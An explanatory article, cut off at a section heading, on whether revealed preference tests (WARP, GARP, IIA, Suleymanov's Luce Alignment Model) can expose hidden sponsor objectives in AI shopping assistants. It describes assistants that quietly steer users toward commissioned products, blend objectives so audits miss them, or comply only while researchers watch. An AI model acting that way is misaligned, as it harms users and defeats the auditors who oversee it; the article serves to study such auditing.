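# Can revealed preference tests expose hidden objectives in AI recommendations?

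## What revealed preference tests are and what they can be asked

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that infers preferences from choices. An economist records what someone chose and what else was available, then checks whether one stable preference could explain all the choices. Economists developed the theory to study shoppers, but its mathematics doesn't require a human chooser, and researchers have recently begun applying it to language models.

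Suppose a user describes the laptop she wants to a shopping assistant built on a language model, and the assistant recommends one from those in stock. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on only some of the laptops. The user cannot see the commission or inspect the model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that people delegate such decisions expecting the system to act in their interest, although the model never observes their true preferences and has to infer them from prompts, earlier conversation, past behavior and demographic details. A poor recommendation may therefore mean that the model inferred her preferences incorrectly. It may also mean that the commission, a hidden objective the user was never told about, influenced the recommendation. The auditor's choice of test determines what they can learn about the cause from the recommendations alone.

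### Menus, rankings and WARP

A menu is the set of options from which the assistant recommends one. Three laptops A, B and C give four menus with more than one option: {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. A choice function lists what the assistant recommends from every menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the function more generally, as returning every option the chooser has not ruled out, which allows ties. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) uses a single-valued version, which is enough for an assistant that names one laptop. It also drops the usual assumption in economics that the recommended item is on the menu. In its example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the model's definition of "economics literature" was broader than the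 user's.

A preference here is a ranking of all the options without ties. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. For a short list of laptops, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 describe the same preference. Choices are rationalizable if there is a single ranking under which the chooser took the highest-ranked option on every menu.

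Using revealed preference tests doesn't require believing that a language model wants things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between behaviorists, who hold that preferences are only patterns in choice, and mentalists, who hold that they are states of mind. Mentalists deny that machines have such states, but they can accept that a machine's behavior may fit a ranking, which is all the tests require.

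The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out the simplest kind of inconsistency, in which the assistant recommends x from a menu that contains y, and y from a menu that contains x. Suppose it recommends laptop A from {A, B} and laptop B from {A, B, C}. These recommendations violate WARP and are not rationalizable, because the first requires a ranking with A above B and the second requires B above A. Laptop C matters only because it is on the second menu, since the assistant never recommends it. The argument uses no prices and no information about what the user wanted.

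WARP compares two menus at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies that involve three or more. Suppose the assistant recommends A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. No two of these recommendations conflict, but no ranking could produce all three, because it would have to place A above B, B above C and C above A. WARP detects the problem once the menu {A, B, C} is added, because any recommendation from it contradicts one of the pairs. An auditor who has a recommendation for every menu can therefore rely on WARP alone, but an auditor with gaps in the data needs a condition that also rules out longer cycles. Richter's congruence axiom (1966) does this by forbidding any chain of choices that leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way. It applies to any kind of option, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah,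 2024) presents it alongside the better-known results for consumers.

### Budgets, GARP and Afriat's theorem

Most of the classical theory concerns a chooser who divides money among goods. The menu is then every bundle the money can buy, so the chooser passes over infinitely many alternatives with a single purchase. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models in this form. The tester gives the model a role, a set of prices and an income, has it allocate the money, then repeats this with different prices and incomes.

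In a small example with two goods, a chooser buys the bundle (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), meaning 1 per unit of the first good and 2 per unit of the second. At prices (2, 1), it buys (4, 2).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Bundle passed over | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |

On the first occasion, the chooser could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over, enough to buy a little more of both goods. If more is better, it must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the second choice shows that it strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4). Both times, the chooser bought more of whichever good was more expensive. An assistant that steered its user toward expensive items would produce this pattern, and so would a person who takes a high price as a sign of quality.

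Economists call bundle x revealed preferred to bundle y if the chooser bought x at prices at which y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of choices that loops back to its start and contains a strict preference. The table shows a loop of length two. With only two goods, an auditor only has to look for loops of this length, and WARP and GARP coincide, as Dziewulski and colleagues note. With three or more goods, a chooser can pass every pairwise comparison and still violate GARP through a longer loop.

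The test needs the assumption that more is better, because without it a chooser could be indifferent among all bundles, and any purchases would be consistent with that indifference. The laptop example needs the ban on ties for the same reason. An assistant that ranked all the laptops equally could recommend any of them from any menu without contradicting itself.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing, concave utility function explains it. (Increasing means that more of any good is better; concave means, roughly, that each further unit adds less.) If such a function explains the choices, utility never falls along a revealed preference chain and rises at each strict step, so a loop with a strict step would give some bundle more utility than itself. More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so any data free of such loops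 can be explained by such a function.

The proof runs through a set of inequalities. For each purchase t, look for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the value of an extra unit of money, such that every other purchase s satisfies

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

In the example the rejected bundle is always 2 cheaper, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive. The inequalities can be satisfied if the chooser instead buys more of the cheaper good, (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase still costs 10, but the alternative would have cost 14, so u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 meet both conditions. One utility function that fits these purchases is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂. It gives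 10 to both purchases, and no other bundle within either budget scores higher. The general construction takes the minimum over one such expression for each purchase.

Many consistency checks on language models cover only some symptoms of inconsistency, so a model that passes them might fail a new one. GARP differs because of the "exactly when" in the theorem. As Andrews stresses, a model that satisfies GARP cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same data, because a utility function that explains every choice is known to exist. An auditor therefore cannot show, by analysing those same choices further, that they lack a single objective. The theorem does not limit what that objective is, however, and in general many different utility functions explain the same finite data.

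GARP, the budget version of the test, can raise a false alarm when goods such as laptops come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which the prices of two goods are (3, 2) and then (2, 3), and the chooser buys one unit of the more expensive good each time. This violates GARP. Yet the choices are rational for a chooser who has 3 to spend and cares only about the number of units, because it can afford only one unit and is indifferent between the goods. The false alarm disappears if the chooser can spend the leftover money on something divisible that it values. Menus and WARP are a more natural fit for an assistant that recommends one laptop from a list, while GARP is mainly useful in experiments with budgets.

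These ideas took about forty-five years to reach this form. Paul Samuelson introduced the weak axiom in 1938, hoping to rid economics of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and to define preference by choice alone. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces what came next. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom from pairs of choices to chains of them, but he and Samuelson assumed that the economist could observe a consumer's entire demand function, the response to every possible price. Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, the only kind of data available in practice. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 made the argument clearer, and Varian gave GARP its name and a fast procedure for checking it. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) surveys later extensions to risk, uncertainty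 and choice over time. Samuelson's hope of doing without utility did not work out, and economists today use the theory mostly to test whether choices fit a preference.

### Could any preference explain the choices?

Everything so far describes the coherence test, which checks whether any preference at all could rationalize the choices. It is easy to confuse this with checking whether the user's preference could rationalize them, or whether they look like a mixture of two preferences. The three checks can give different results on the same data.

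Suppose the user ranks laptops A, B and C from best to worst, while the commission is highest on C, lower on B and zero on A. Three assistants face all four menus.

| Assistant | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, B, C} | Does some ranking fit? | Does the user's ranking fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | A | A | B | A | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the commission | B | C | C | C | Yes | No |
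| Follows the user on pairs, recommends B from all three | A | A | B | B | No | No |

The assistant that considers only the commission passes the coherence test because its choices follow the ranking C, B, A. The test can't detect that this is the company's ranking and the reverse of the user's. An assistant that weighed both interests would also pass. If it scored each laptop by giving 70% weight to user satisfaction and 30% to commission, and always recommended the highest score, its choices would again follow a single ranking (barring ties). By the definition of rationalizability, no set of menus over the same laptops could make it fail as long as the scores stayed fixed. Passing shows that the recommendations are consistent, but doesn't rule out that they serve only the sponsor.

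Failing the test means that no fixed ranking produced the recommendations. In the last row of the table, the assistant may be recommending a sponsored laptop when a longer list makes this harder to notice. But an assistant with no sponsor would produce the same row if it tended to overlook the first item on longer lists. Some failures don't reflect a fault at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who takes no dessert when the only fruit left is a single apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices violate WARP, but they are sensible. The size of a failure can also matter. For budget data, economists measure it with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1.

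### Could the user's preference explain them?

The user-preference test is more demanding than the coherence test because it allows only rankings that agree with what the user has stated. Any assistant that passes it also passes the coherence test, but an assistant can pass the coherence test and fail this one, as the commission-driven assistant does. If the user has given a full ranking, the user-preference test also needs far less data. An assistant fails it by recommending B from {A, B} just once when the user prefers A, whereas it can never fail a coherence test on one menu.

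However, users rarely give a full ranking, and a pass is weaker evidence when they state fewer preferences. If this user had said only that she prefers A to B, an assistant could recommend C from every menu that includes it and A from {A, B}. The ranking C, A, B agrees with her statement and explains all of the recommendations, so the assistant would pass even if its hidden objective were to promote C.

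A failed test shows that the assistant departed from the stated preference, but not why. Assistants can make many errors even without a sponsor. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which subjects guided an AI agent with either written instructions or a record of their past choices, then made new choices themselves. The agent correctly predicted 71% of the new choices from instructions and 74% from past choices. No commission was involved, so the errors may have come from the instructions, the model's use of them or the subjects' own inconsistency.

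In practice, too, a model's coherence can be poor evidence that it follows its user's priorities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested models on medical diagnosis tasks. They had each model state the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, decide whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From the decisions, they estimated how heavily the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm, and measured coherence by counting how many decisions fitted those weights. Then they asked the model to describe its own weights and instructed it to adopt others. Many of the models were fairly coherent, but all of them struggled to describe the weights their decisions implied or to adopt the ones they were given.

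### Do they look like a mixture of two?

The two-objective test is for cases where two parties may share control of the choices. It comes from economists' work on households. Families often fail GARP when economists treat them as one person, and one explanation is that two people with different preferences are spending the same money. In the test Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe, the economist sees only the household's total purchases. The economist then searches for a way to divide the purchases between the two members, and to set what each would pay for shared goods such as heating, so that both members satisfy GARP. If no division works, the two-person explanation fails too.

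For an assistant, the two parties would be the user and whoever profits from the sale. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI that follows the user's preferences with a fixed probability, called compliance, and its own preferences the rest of the time. The data are the probabilities of each recommendation when the assistant faces the same menu repeatedly. A mixture of this kind generally violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds of choosing x over y do not depend on what else is on the menu.

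The fixed probability makes it possible for recommendations to fail the test. If an auditor could choose which of two rankings applied to each menu, two rankings could explain any set of recommendations among three laptops. When the recommendations from the three pairs are consistent with one another, one ranking explains them and a second explains the recommendation from the full menu. When they form a cycle, one ranking explains two of them, and a second can be chosen to explain the third and the recommendation from the full menu. A two-objective test therefore needs some rule for when each ranking applies.

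This rule limits what the test can find. The third assistant in the table always recommends A from {A, B} and always recommends B from {A, B, C}. If it used two rankings, each with a fixed, nonzero probability, both would have to place A above B to produce the first result and B first to produce the second. No ranking can do both. An assistant that pushes the sponsor's product only on long menus would therefore fail a fixed-probability test for two objectives, even though it has two. Failing the test does not rule out a hidden objective, because it shows only that this kind of mixture does not describe the choices.

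Passing a test for a mixture of two preferences is informative only if the recommendations also fail the coherence test, because a single preference counts as a mixture in which one side has all the weight. If two preferences can explain the recommendations but one cannot, the auditor has a reason to suspect divided control. But an auditor who sees only recommendations cannot tell which preference belongs to the user. Suleymanov shows that swapping the user's preferences with the AI's, and the compliance probability with its complement, leaves the predicted recommendations unchanged.

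Researchers and auditors can take three views of these tests. The first is that a second objective leaves a pattern in the recommendations that an auditor can detect without knowing what the user wanted. Suleymanov's model is the most developed case for this view. The second is that a sponsor's objective can be coherent, in which case only a test against the user's own preferences can detect it. The third is that a failed test does not identify any objective. This view draws on work such as Kops and Tsakas's model, in which recommendations can violate WARP because the AI misread the menu, even though it follows one stable ranking throughout.

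## The view that a second objective shows in the pattern of choices

Suppose an assistant switches at random between serving its user and serving its sponsor. No single recommendation exposes the sponsor's influence, because each one is a sensible choice for one of the two parties. But the user and the sponsor would react differently to a change in the menu of options, so the mixture of their choices can shift in ways that one party's choices would not. An auditor who sees enough recommendations could then detect the second objective without knowing anything about the user. Suleymanov, an economist at Purdue University, formalized this idea in March 2026 as the Luce Alignment Model.

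### Choice probabilities and the Luce rule

Each assistant in the earlier laptop examples always recommended the same laptop from the same menu. Real assistants may answer the same question differently each time, as people do. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they saw the same set of options again. Suleymanov's model therefore uses choice probabilities, where p(x, S) is the probability that the assistant recommends option x from menu S. An auditor estimates p(x, S) by presenting the menu many times and counting how often the assistant recommends x.

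A ranking is too strict a standard for such data. An assistant that recommends A from {A, B} 60% of the time, and B otherwise, already fits no single ranking. The Luce rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, is looser. It gives each option a positive number u(x), its utility, and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to that number:

p(x, S) = u(x) / u(S),

where u(S) is the sum of the utilities on the menu. Suppose the user's utilities for laptops A, B and C are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. From all three she picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. From {A, B} she picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Doubling every utility changes nothing, but the ratios between them now matter as well as their order. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the rule is equivalent to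 the multinomial logit model, which economists routinely fit to choice data. Neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use it under the name softmax.

In this example the odds of A over B are 3 to 2 on both menus. Adding C lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at u(A)/u(B). This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): for any two menus S and T that contain both x and y,

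p(x, S) / p(y, S) = p(x, T) / p(y, T).

Conversely, if every option has a positive probability on every menu, and the odds between any two options never depend on the menu, then some set of utilities generates the choices by the Luce rule. IIA therefore tests choice probabilities for coherence, much as WARP tests the choices of an assistant that always picks the same option from a given menu.

### Alignment and compliance

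The Luce Alignment Model has two utilities. The user's is u, and the assistant's own is v. With probability α the assistant chooses as the user would, by the Luce rule with u. Otherwise it chooses by the Luce rule with v. Its recommendations from a menu S then have the probabilities

p(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S).

Suleymanov calls v the AI's intrinsic utility and leaves its origin open. This utility could come from a sponsor's commission or from an unintended training bias.

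The model separates compliance (α) from alignment (the similarity of u and v). An assistant with a very different v may still behave well if α is close to 1, and an assistant whose v is proportional to u behaves perfectly at any α.

An auditor who sees only current behavior cannot distinguish a perfectly aligned assistant from a perfectly compliant one, because both choose exactly as the user would. Suleymanov argues that they carry different risks. If the assistant's utility v starts out equal to the user's utility u and drifts slightly, the user loses little at any level of compliance α. If v is far from u and only compliance protects her, a small drop in α can leave her much worse off. In the extreme case, v is proportional to 1/u, so the user's best option is the assistant's worst.

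### Why switching changes the odds

Suleymanov's three-option example fits the laptops. The user's utilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, as above. The assistant's utilities are 1, 2 and 3, which reverses the user's ranking and matches the order of the commissions in the earlier example. Compliance is 1/2. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Who chooses | Laptop | {A, B, C} | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} |
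|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A | 1/3 | 7/15 | 1/2 | – |
| Assistant | B | 1/3 | 8/15 | – | 8/15 |
| Assistant | C | 1/3 | – | 1/2 | 7/15 |
| User | A | 1/2 | 3/5 | 3/4 | – |
| User | B | 1/3 | 2/5 | – | 2/3 |
| User | C | 1/6 | – | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The assistant recommends laptops A, B and C equally often when all three are on the menu, which looks like indifference. When C is missing, the odds of A over B fall from 1:1 to 7:8. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which removing C should not change those odds.

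On the menu {A, B}, half of the recommendations follow the user's utility and half follow the assistant's. The user cares little for C, so adding it draws away only 1/6 of the recommendations that follow the user's utility, but half of those that follow the assistant's. Of the remaining recommendations for A or B, 5/8 follow the user's utility. The user favors A more than the assistant does, so A's share of the recommendations for A or B rises from 7/15 to 1/2.

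The odds for a pair stay the same only if u and v already give the same odds for it, or if the added option takes the same share of recommendations under each. The second case occurs here when B is added to {A, C}. B takes a third of the recommendations under both u and v, so the odds between A and C remain even, and an auditor who checked only that pair would find no sign of a second objective.

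Some other pair must still reveal the mixture. Let r(x) = u(x)/v(x), which measures how much more the user values an option than the assistant does. An added option takes equal shares from both utilities only if its r is a particular weighted average of the r values of the other two. Among three options with different r values, only the middle one can be such an average, so removing either of the others changes the odds between the remaining two. It follows that recommendations from this model satisfy IIA only if α is 0, α is 1, or v is proportional to u, which is Suleymanov's first proposition.

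This makes IIA a test for a hidden objective that requires no information about the user, but only if the Luce rule correctly describes choices made with a single utility. That is a large assumption. Gul and colleagues discuss a well-known example by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a traveler with no second objective violates IIA because two of the three options are nearly identical buses.

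### Recovering the hidden utility when the user's choices are known

An auditor who also knows the user's choice probabilities can go beyond detection and use the model to calculate α and v exactly. Suleymanov calls this the laboratory setting. The auditor can get these probabilities by asking a real user to choose before the assistant does, or by inventing a user with known utilities and giving the assistant that user's choices as a guide.

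The calculation measures how far the odds for a pair x and y shift between menus S and T. The assistant's own instability is

D = p(x, S) p(y, T) − p(y, S) p(x, T),

which is zero when the odds are the same on both menus. The composite instability compares the assistant with the user. Writing h for the user's probabilities, it is

F = [p(x, S) h(y, T) − p(y, S) h(x, T)] + [h(x, S) p(y, T) − h(y, S) p(x, T)].

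The first bracket measures the error from using the assistant's odds on S to predict the user's odds on T, and the second measures the error from doing the reverse.

Let a stand for the probabilities the assistant would have if it always followed v, so that p = αh + (1 − α)a. Substitute this into D and multiply out. The terms in α² add up to the user's own instability, which is zero because the user follows the Luce rule. The terms in (1 − α)² vanish for the same reason. Only the cross terms survive, so D = α(1 − α)K, where K is the composite instability of h and a. The same substitution in F leaves (1 − α)K. Dividing one by the other gives

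α = D / F.

For laptops A and B, with S the full menu and T = {A, B}, the numbers are

D = (1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45,

F = (1/3)(2/5) − (1/3)(3/5) + (1/2)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 2/45,

so α = (1/45)/(2/45) = 1/2. The auditor can now subtract the user's part from the assistant's probabilities. On the full menu, (p − h/2)/(1/2) gives 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. These are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so v = (1, 2, 3), while the user's own choices give u = (1, 2/3, 1/3). The auditor has recovered the commission's order from recommendations that looked even-handed on the full menu.

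The same data can also test the model. Laptops B and C give D = −1/45 and F = −2/45, which imply the same α. A and C give zero for both, so they provide no information about α. If different pairs had given different values, no single α could have explained the data. Suleymanov proves that the model holds if and only if the data meet a short list of such conditions. Among them, the ratio D/F must be constant and between 0 and 1, and the assistant must recommend every option more than α times as often as the user would pick it. An auditor with laboratory data can therefore reject the model if a condition fails, which guards against reading a hidden utility into every irregularity.

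### When the auditor sees only recommendations

In what Suleymanov calls the field setting, the user's choices are not observed. This case is harder, and it matters most for the first view, whose appeal is that it doesn't require knowing the user's preferences. Recovery is still possible, but the method requires at least four options.

Suleymanov's example has options A, B, C and D. The user's utilities are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the assistant's are 1, 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and α is 3/4. The auditor sees only the mixed probabilities on the 11 menus with two or more options. Since only ratios matter, the auditor can set both utilities of A to 1 and then find the utilities of B.

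Let k be a guess at the user's utility for B. For any menu S that contains A and B, calculate the gap

g(S) = k · p(A, S) − p(B, S).

If the guess is right, the user picks B exactly k times as often as A, so the recommendations that follow the user cancel out of the gap. Only those that follow v remain, and their contribution is inversely proportional to v(S), the total of the assistant's utilities on the menu. The reciprocal 1/g(S) is therefore proportional to v(S). Totals obey a simple rule: the total for {A, B, C, D} plus the total for {A, B} equals the total for {A, B, C} plus the total for {A, B, D}, because both sides count A and B twice and C and D once. A correct guess must then satisfy

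1/g(ABCD) + 1/g(AB) = 1/g(ABC) + 1/g(ABD).

For k = 2, the four gaps are 1/8, 1/6, 3/22 and 3/20, and the equation becomes 8 + 6 = 22/3 + 20/3, where both sides equal 14. The method needs four options because the rule uses two besides A and B.

The assistant's own utility for B satisfies the same equation, because the argument works equally well with the two utilities exchanged. The equation is a cubic with three solutions, 2, 4/5 and 263/196 (about 1.34), one of which is spurious. To identify it, the auditor takes the solutions two at a time and calculates the compliance α that would produce the observed probabilities on {A, B}. The pair 2 and 4/5 gives 3/4 or 1/4, depending on which value belongs to the user. The pair 2 and 1.34 gives about 0.41 or 0.59. The pair 4/5 and 1.34 is impossible because it would require a negative probability. After repeating this for C and D, the auditor finds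 that only 3/4 or 1/4 works for all the options. By requiring the same α throughout, the auditor can also tell that the 2 for B belongs with the 4 for C and the 5 for D.

A fourth option helps so much because it adds many more probabilities than unknowns. With three options, the menus supply five independent probabilities and the model has five unknowns (two utilities for each party, plus α), so no probabilities are left over to test the model. With four options, there are 17 probabilities for seven unknowns, so an arbitrary set of recommendations is very unlikely to fit.

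The result is generic, meaning that it can fail for exceptional values of the utilities and α. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) require these values to form a set of measure zero, so utilities drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never land on one. They prove that mixtures of two Luce rules are generically recoverable from menus of three when there are at least four options, and from pairs alone when there are at least five. In *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, Tang (2020) treated the case in which the mixing probability is already known. Even then, three options do not always determine the utilities, although the exceptions are again negligible. Tang conjectured from numerical experiments that there are no exceptions with four or more options. Suleymanov's method gives an explicit procedure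 that does not require α in advance. Its last step, matching the values across options, fails when α is exactly 1/2 because the two parties then have equal weight. All of these results assume exact probabilities, which an auditor could only approximate, using many repetitions.

Even with perfect data, an auditor can be unable to tell which utility is the user's and which is the assistant's, a problem Suleymanov calls a label swap. In the four-option example, an assistant that follows its user three times out of four produces the same data as one that follows a user with the opposite tastes one time out of four. The auditor learns that two quite different utilities drive the choices and how far apart they are, but not whether the user gets her way 75% or 25% of the time. Assuming that compliance exceeds 1/2 would resolve this, but whether the assistant mostly serves its user is often what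 the auditor wants to find out.

Suleymanov also suggests comparing the α from the laboratory with the α from the field. A difference would reveal an assistant that follows its user while researchers are watching and its own utility otherwise. The label swap complicates the comparison, since a field result of "0.9 or 0.1" fits both an assistant that stayed compliant and one that stopped complying. An auditor who had recovered v in the laboratory could look for the same utilities in the field, if the options were the same and v had not changed.

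### Earlier tests for two deciders

Economists looked for two sets of preferences behind one set of choices well before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, Manzini and Mariotti (2016) study a chooser who follows one ranking with a fixed probability and another the rest of the time. Suleymanov's model approaches this one as both Luce rules become nearly deterministic. Suppose the user ranks the laptops A, B, C, the sponsor ranks them C, B, A, and the assistant follows the user's ranking 70% of the time.

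| Laptop | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} | {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | – | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 0% |
| C | – | 30% | 30% | 30% |

B is chosen regularly from both of its two-laptop menus but never from the full one. Manzini and Mariotti show that this pattern holds generally when there are two rankings. If the probability of choosing an option differs between two menus, and is below 1 on both, then a different ranking must have put it first on each menu. When the menus are combined, each ranking therefore prefers something else, so the option is never chosen. A is chosen 70% of the time from both of its pairs, because the same ranking puts it first each time, and it keeps that 70% on the combined menu. These two properties, together with the condition that adding options never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, hold exactly when the choices come from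 two rankings with fixed, unequal probabilities.

Both rankings are easy to recover in this model. In each pair, the more frequent ranking places the option with 70% higher, which gives A, B, C. The other ranking follows in the same way. When both probabilities are 1/2, this method doesn't work, and more than one pair of rankings may fit. Manzini, Mariotti and Petri later worked out when choices from pairs alone could have come from at most two rankings, in *The stochastic 2-binary choice problem*.

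The model is much easier to refute than Suleymanov's, since a single stray recommendation of B from the full menu would contradict it. Manzini and Mariotti describe it as an idealization. They also consider a version in which the probabilities vary with the menu, which would cover an assistant that favors its sponsor more often on long lists. Even that version cannot explain an assistant that sometimes recommends each of three laptops from the same list, because two rankings have at most two favorites on any menu.

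The second ranking in such a model may belong to the same party as the first. Manzini and Mariotti's examples include a shopper who is sometimes in a hurry, a person torn between long-run plans and temptation, and a couple whose purchases do not show which partner made them. The mathematics is the same in each case, so a good fit is evidence of two rankings but does not establish where they came from.

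The other main precedent concerns couples. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) developed the two-person household test described earlier. They assume that the household spends efficiently, so that no other affordable purchase would make one member better off without hurting the other. They allow the balance of power between the two to change from one purchase to the next.

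With so much freedom, the test can fail only if the data include at least three goods and three purchases. With only two goods, the economist can always suppose that each member consumes one of them, and nobody can be inconsistent about a single good. With only two purchases, each member may have dictated one. Cherchye and colleagues give the following example of purchases that fail the test.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other two bundles together |
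|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | 45 | 43 |
| (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 8) | 45 | 43 |
| (1, 5, 2) | (1, 8, 2) | 45 | 43 |

Each of the two members has a favorite among the three purchases, so at least one purchase is neither member's favorite. When the household made that purchase, it could have bought both members' favorites together for 43 and had 2 left over. Both members would have been at least as well off, so the purchase was not efficient, and no pair of utilities can explain these data. In a supplement to the paper, Cherchye and colleagues extend the result to any number of deciders, showing that ruling out M deciders requires at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 purchases. An auditor who suspected that a manufacturer and a retailer were both influencing the assistant, alongside the user, would need at least four goods and four purchases to be able to rule out the three-party explanation.

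In the household model, purchases that fail GARP for one decider can pass the test for two only if the balance of power between the two members changes. If the weights on their utilities were constant, the household would always maximize the same weighted sum, and its purchases would satisfy GARP like a single person's.

### Assistants that leave no pattern

Suleymanov's model likewise detects the assistant's influence only when control shifts between the user and the assistant. Three kinds of assistant satisfy IIA: one that always follows the user (α = 1), one whose own utility is proportional to the user's, and one that ignores the user entirely (α = 0). The first two give the user what she would have chosen herself. The third passes, like the commission-driven assistant in the earlier table, because a single utility, v, generates all of its choices. Its recommendations are identical to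 those that a loyal assistant would make for a user whose utility was v, so an auditor who sees only the recommendations cannot distinguish it from the first two.

Laboratory data would expose this assistant, because if its choices satisfy IIA but differ from the user's, α must be 0 in the model. But this test requires comparing the assistant's choices with the user's, a comparison the first view was meant to make unnecessary.

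The evidence weakens before α reaches zero. The instability an auditor can observe is α(1 − α)K, which is largest when the user and the assistant have equal control and shrinks as either one takes over. In the three-laptop example, K is 4/45. With α at 1/2, adding C to the menu raises A's share of the recommendations that go to A or B from 46.7% to 50%. With α at 1/10, the assistant follows its own utility nine times out of ten and the user is far worse off, but the share rises only from 36% to 37.5%, less than half the previous increase.

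An assistant that blends the two objectives also goes undetected, as it did with rankings. Suppose it adds a term for the commission to each laptop's utility for the user, then applies the Luce rule to the totals. The totals are also a set of utilities, so the recommendations satisfy IIA however heavily the commission counts. For a company that wanted to favor sponsored products, adding such a term to its scores is probably at least as easy as building a random switch between two objectives.

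## The view that recommendations must be tested against the user's own preferences

The second view starts with assistants whose hidden objectives leave no pattern in their recommendations. Consistency and loyalty are separate properties, so an auditor testing for loyalty has to compare the recommendations with what the user wants. Kops and Tsakas also separate the two in their model, with one set of conditions for recommendations that match the user's preferences and another for recommendations that are consistent with one another.

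### A commission that never changes

Suppose an assistant scores each laptop by its dollar value to the user plus a fixed commission, and recommends the laptop with the highest score.

| Laptop | Value to the user | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| B | $850 | $80 | $930 |
| C | $700 | $60 | $760 |

The assistant's choices follow the ranking B, A, C, so it passes the coherence test, as any assistant with fixed scores does. The user loses $50 whenever A and B are both available. On the other two menus, {A, C} and {B, C}, the assistant recommends what she would have chosen.

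If the assistant recommends B over A, the user can't lose more than $80, the difference between the two commissions, because B's total must be at least as high as A's. This limit holds only if the assistant gives a dollar of commission the same weight as a dollar of value to the user. If it gave commissions ten times as much weight, it would also recommend C over A, and she would lose $200.

### What steady steering costs the user

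Budget choices measure the damage more precisely. Suppose the user has 100 to spend on two goods, x and y, which each cost 1 per unit. Her utility is √(xy), so she likes a balance of the two. Her best bundle is (50, 50), with a utility of 50.

A sponsor sells x, and the assistant always spends 75% of the user's budget on it. It buys (75, 25), which gives her a utility of √1875, or about 43.3. She could have reached the same utility herself by buying 43.3 units of each good for 86.6. The steering therefore harms her as much as losing 13.4 of her budget of 100.

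These purchases satisfy GARP at any prices because an assistant that always spends three quarters of the budget on x is maximizing a single increasing, concave function, ¾ ln x + ¼ ln y. The same purchases also result from adding a fixed commission to the user's value. Taking the logarithm of her utility gives ½ ln x + ½ ln y, which represents the same preferences. Adding a bonus of ln x for the sponsor gives 1½ ln x + ½ ln y, in which x has three times the weight of y.

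The loss depends on how strongly the assistant steers the user's spending. If it puts a share s of the budget into x, each 100 spent is worth 200√(s(1 − s)) to this user, whatever the prices.

| Share of the budget spent on x | What 100 spent is worth to the user |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 60% | 98.0 |
| 75% | 86.6 |
| 90% | 60.0 |

Moving from 50% to 60% raises the sponsor's sales by a fifth and leaves the user only 2% worse off. Such mild steering can be profitable for the sponsor and hard for the user to notice. All four assistants, including the loyal one, have a CCEI of exactly 1.

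### A commission that changes between menus

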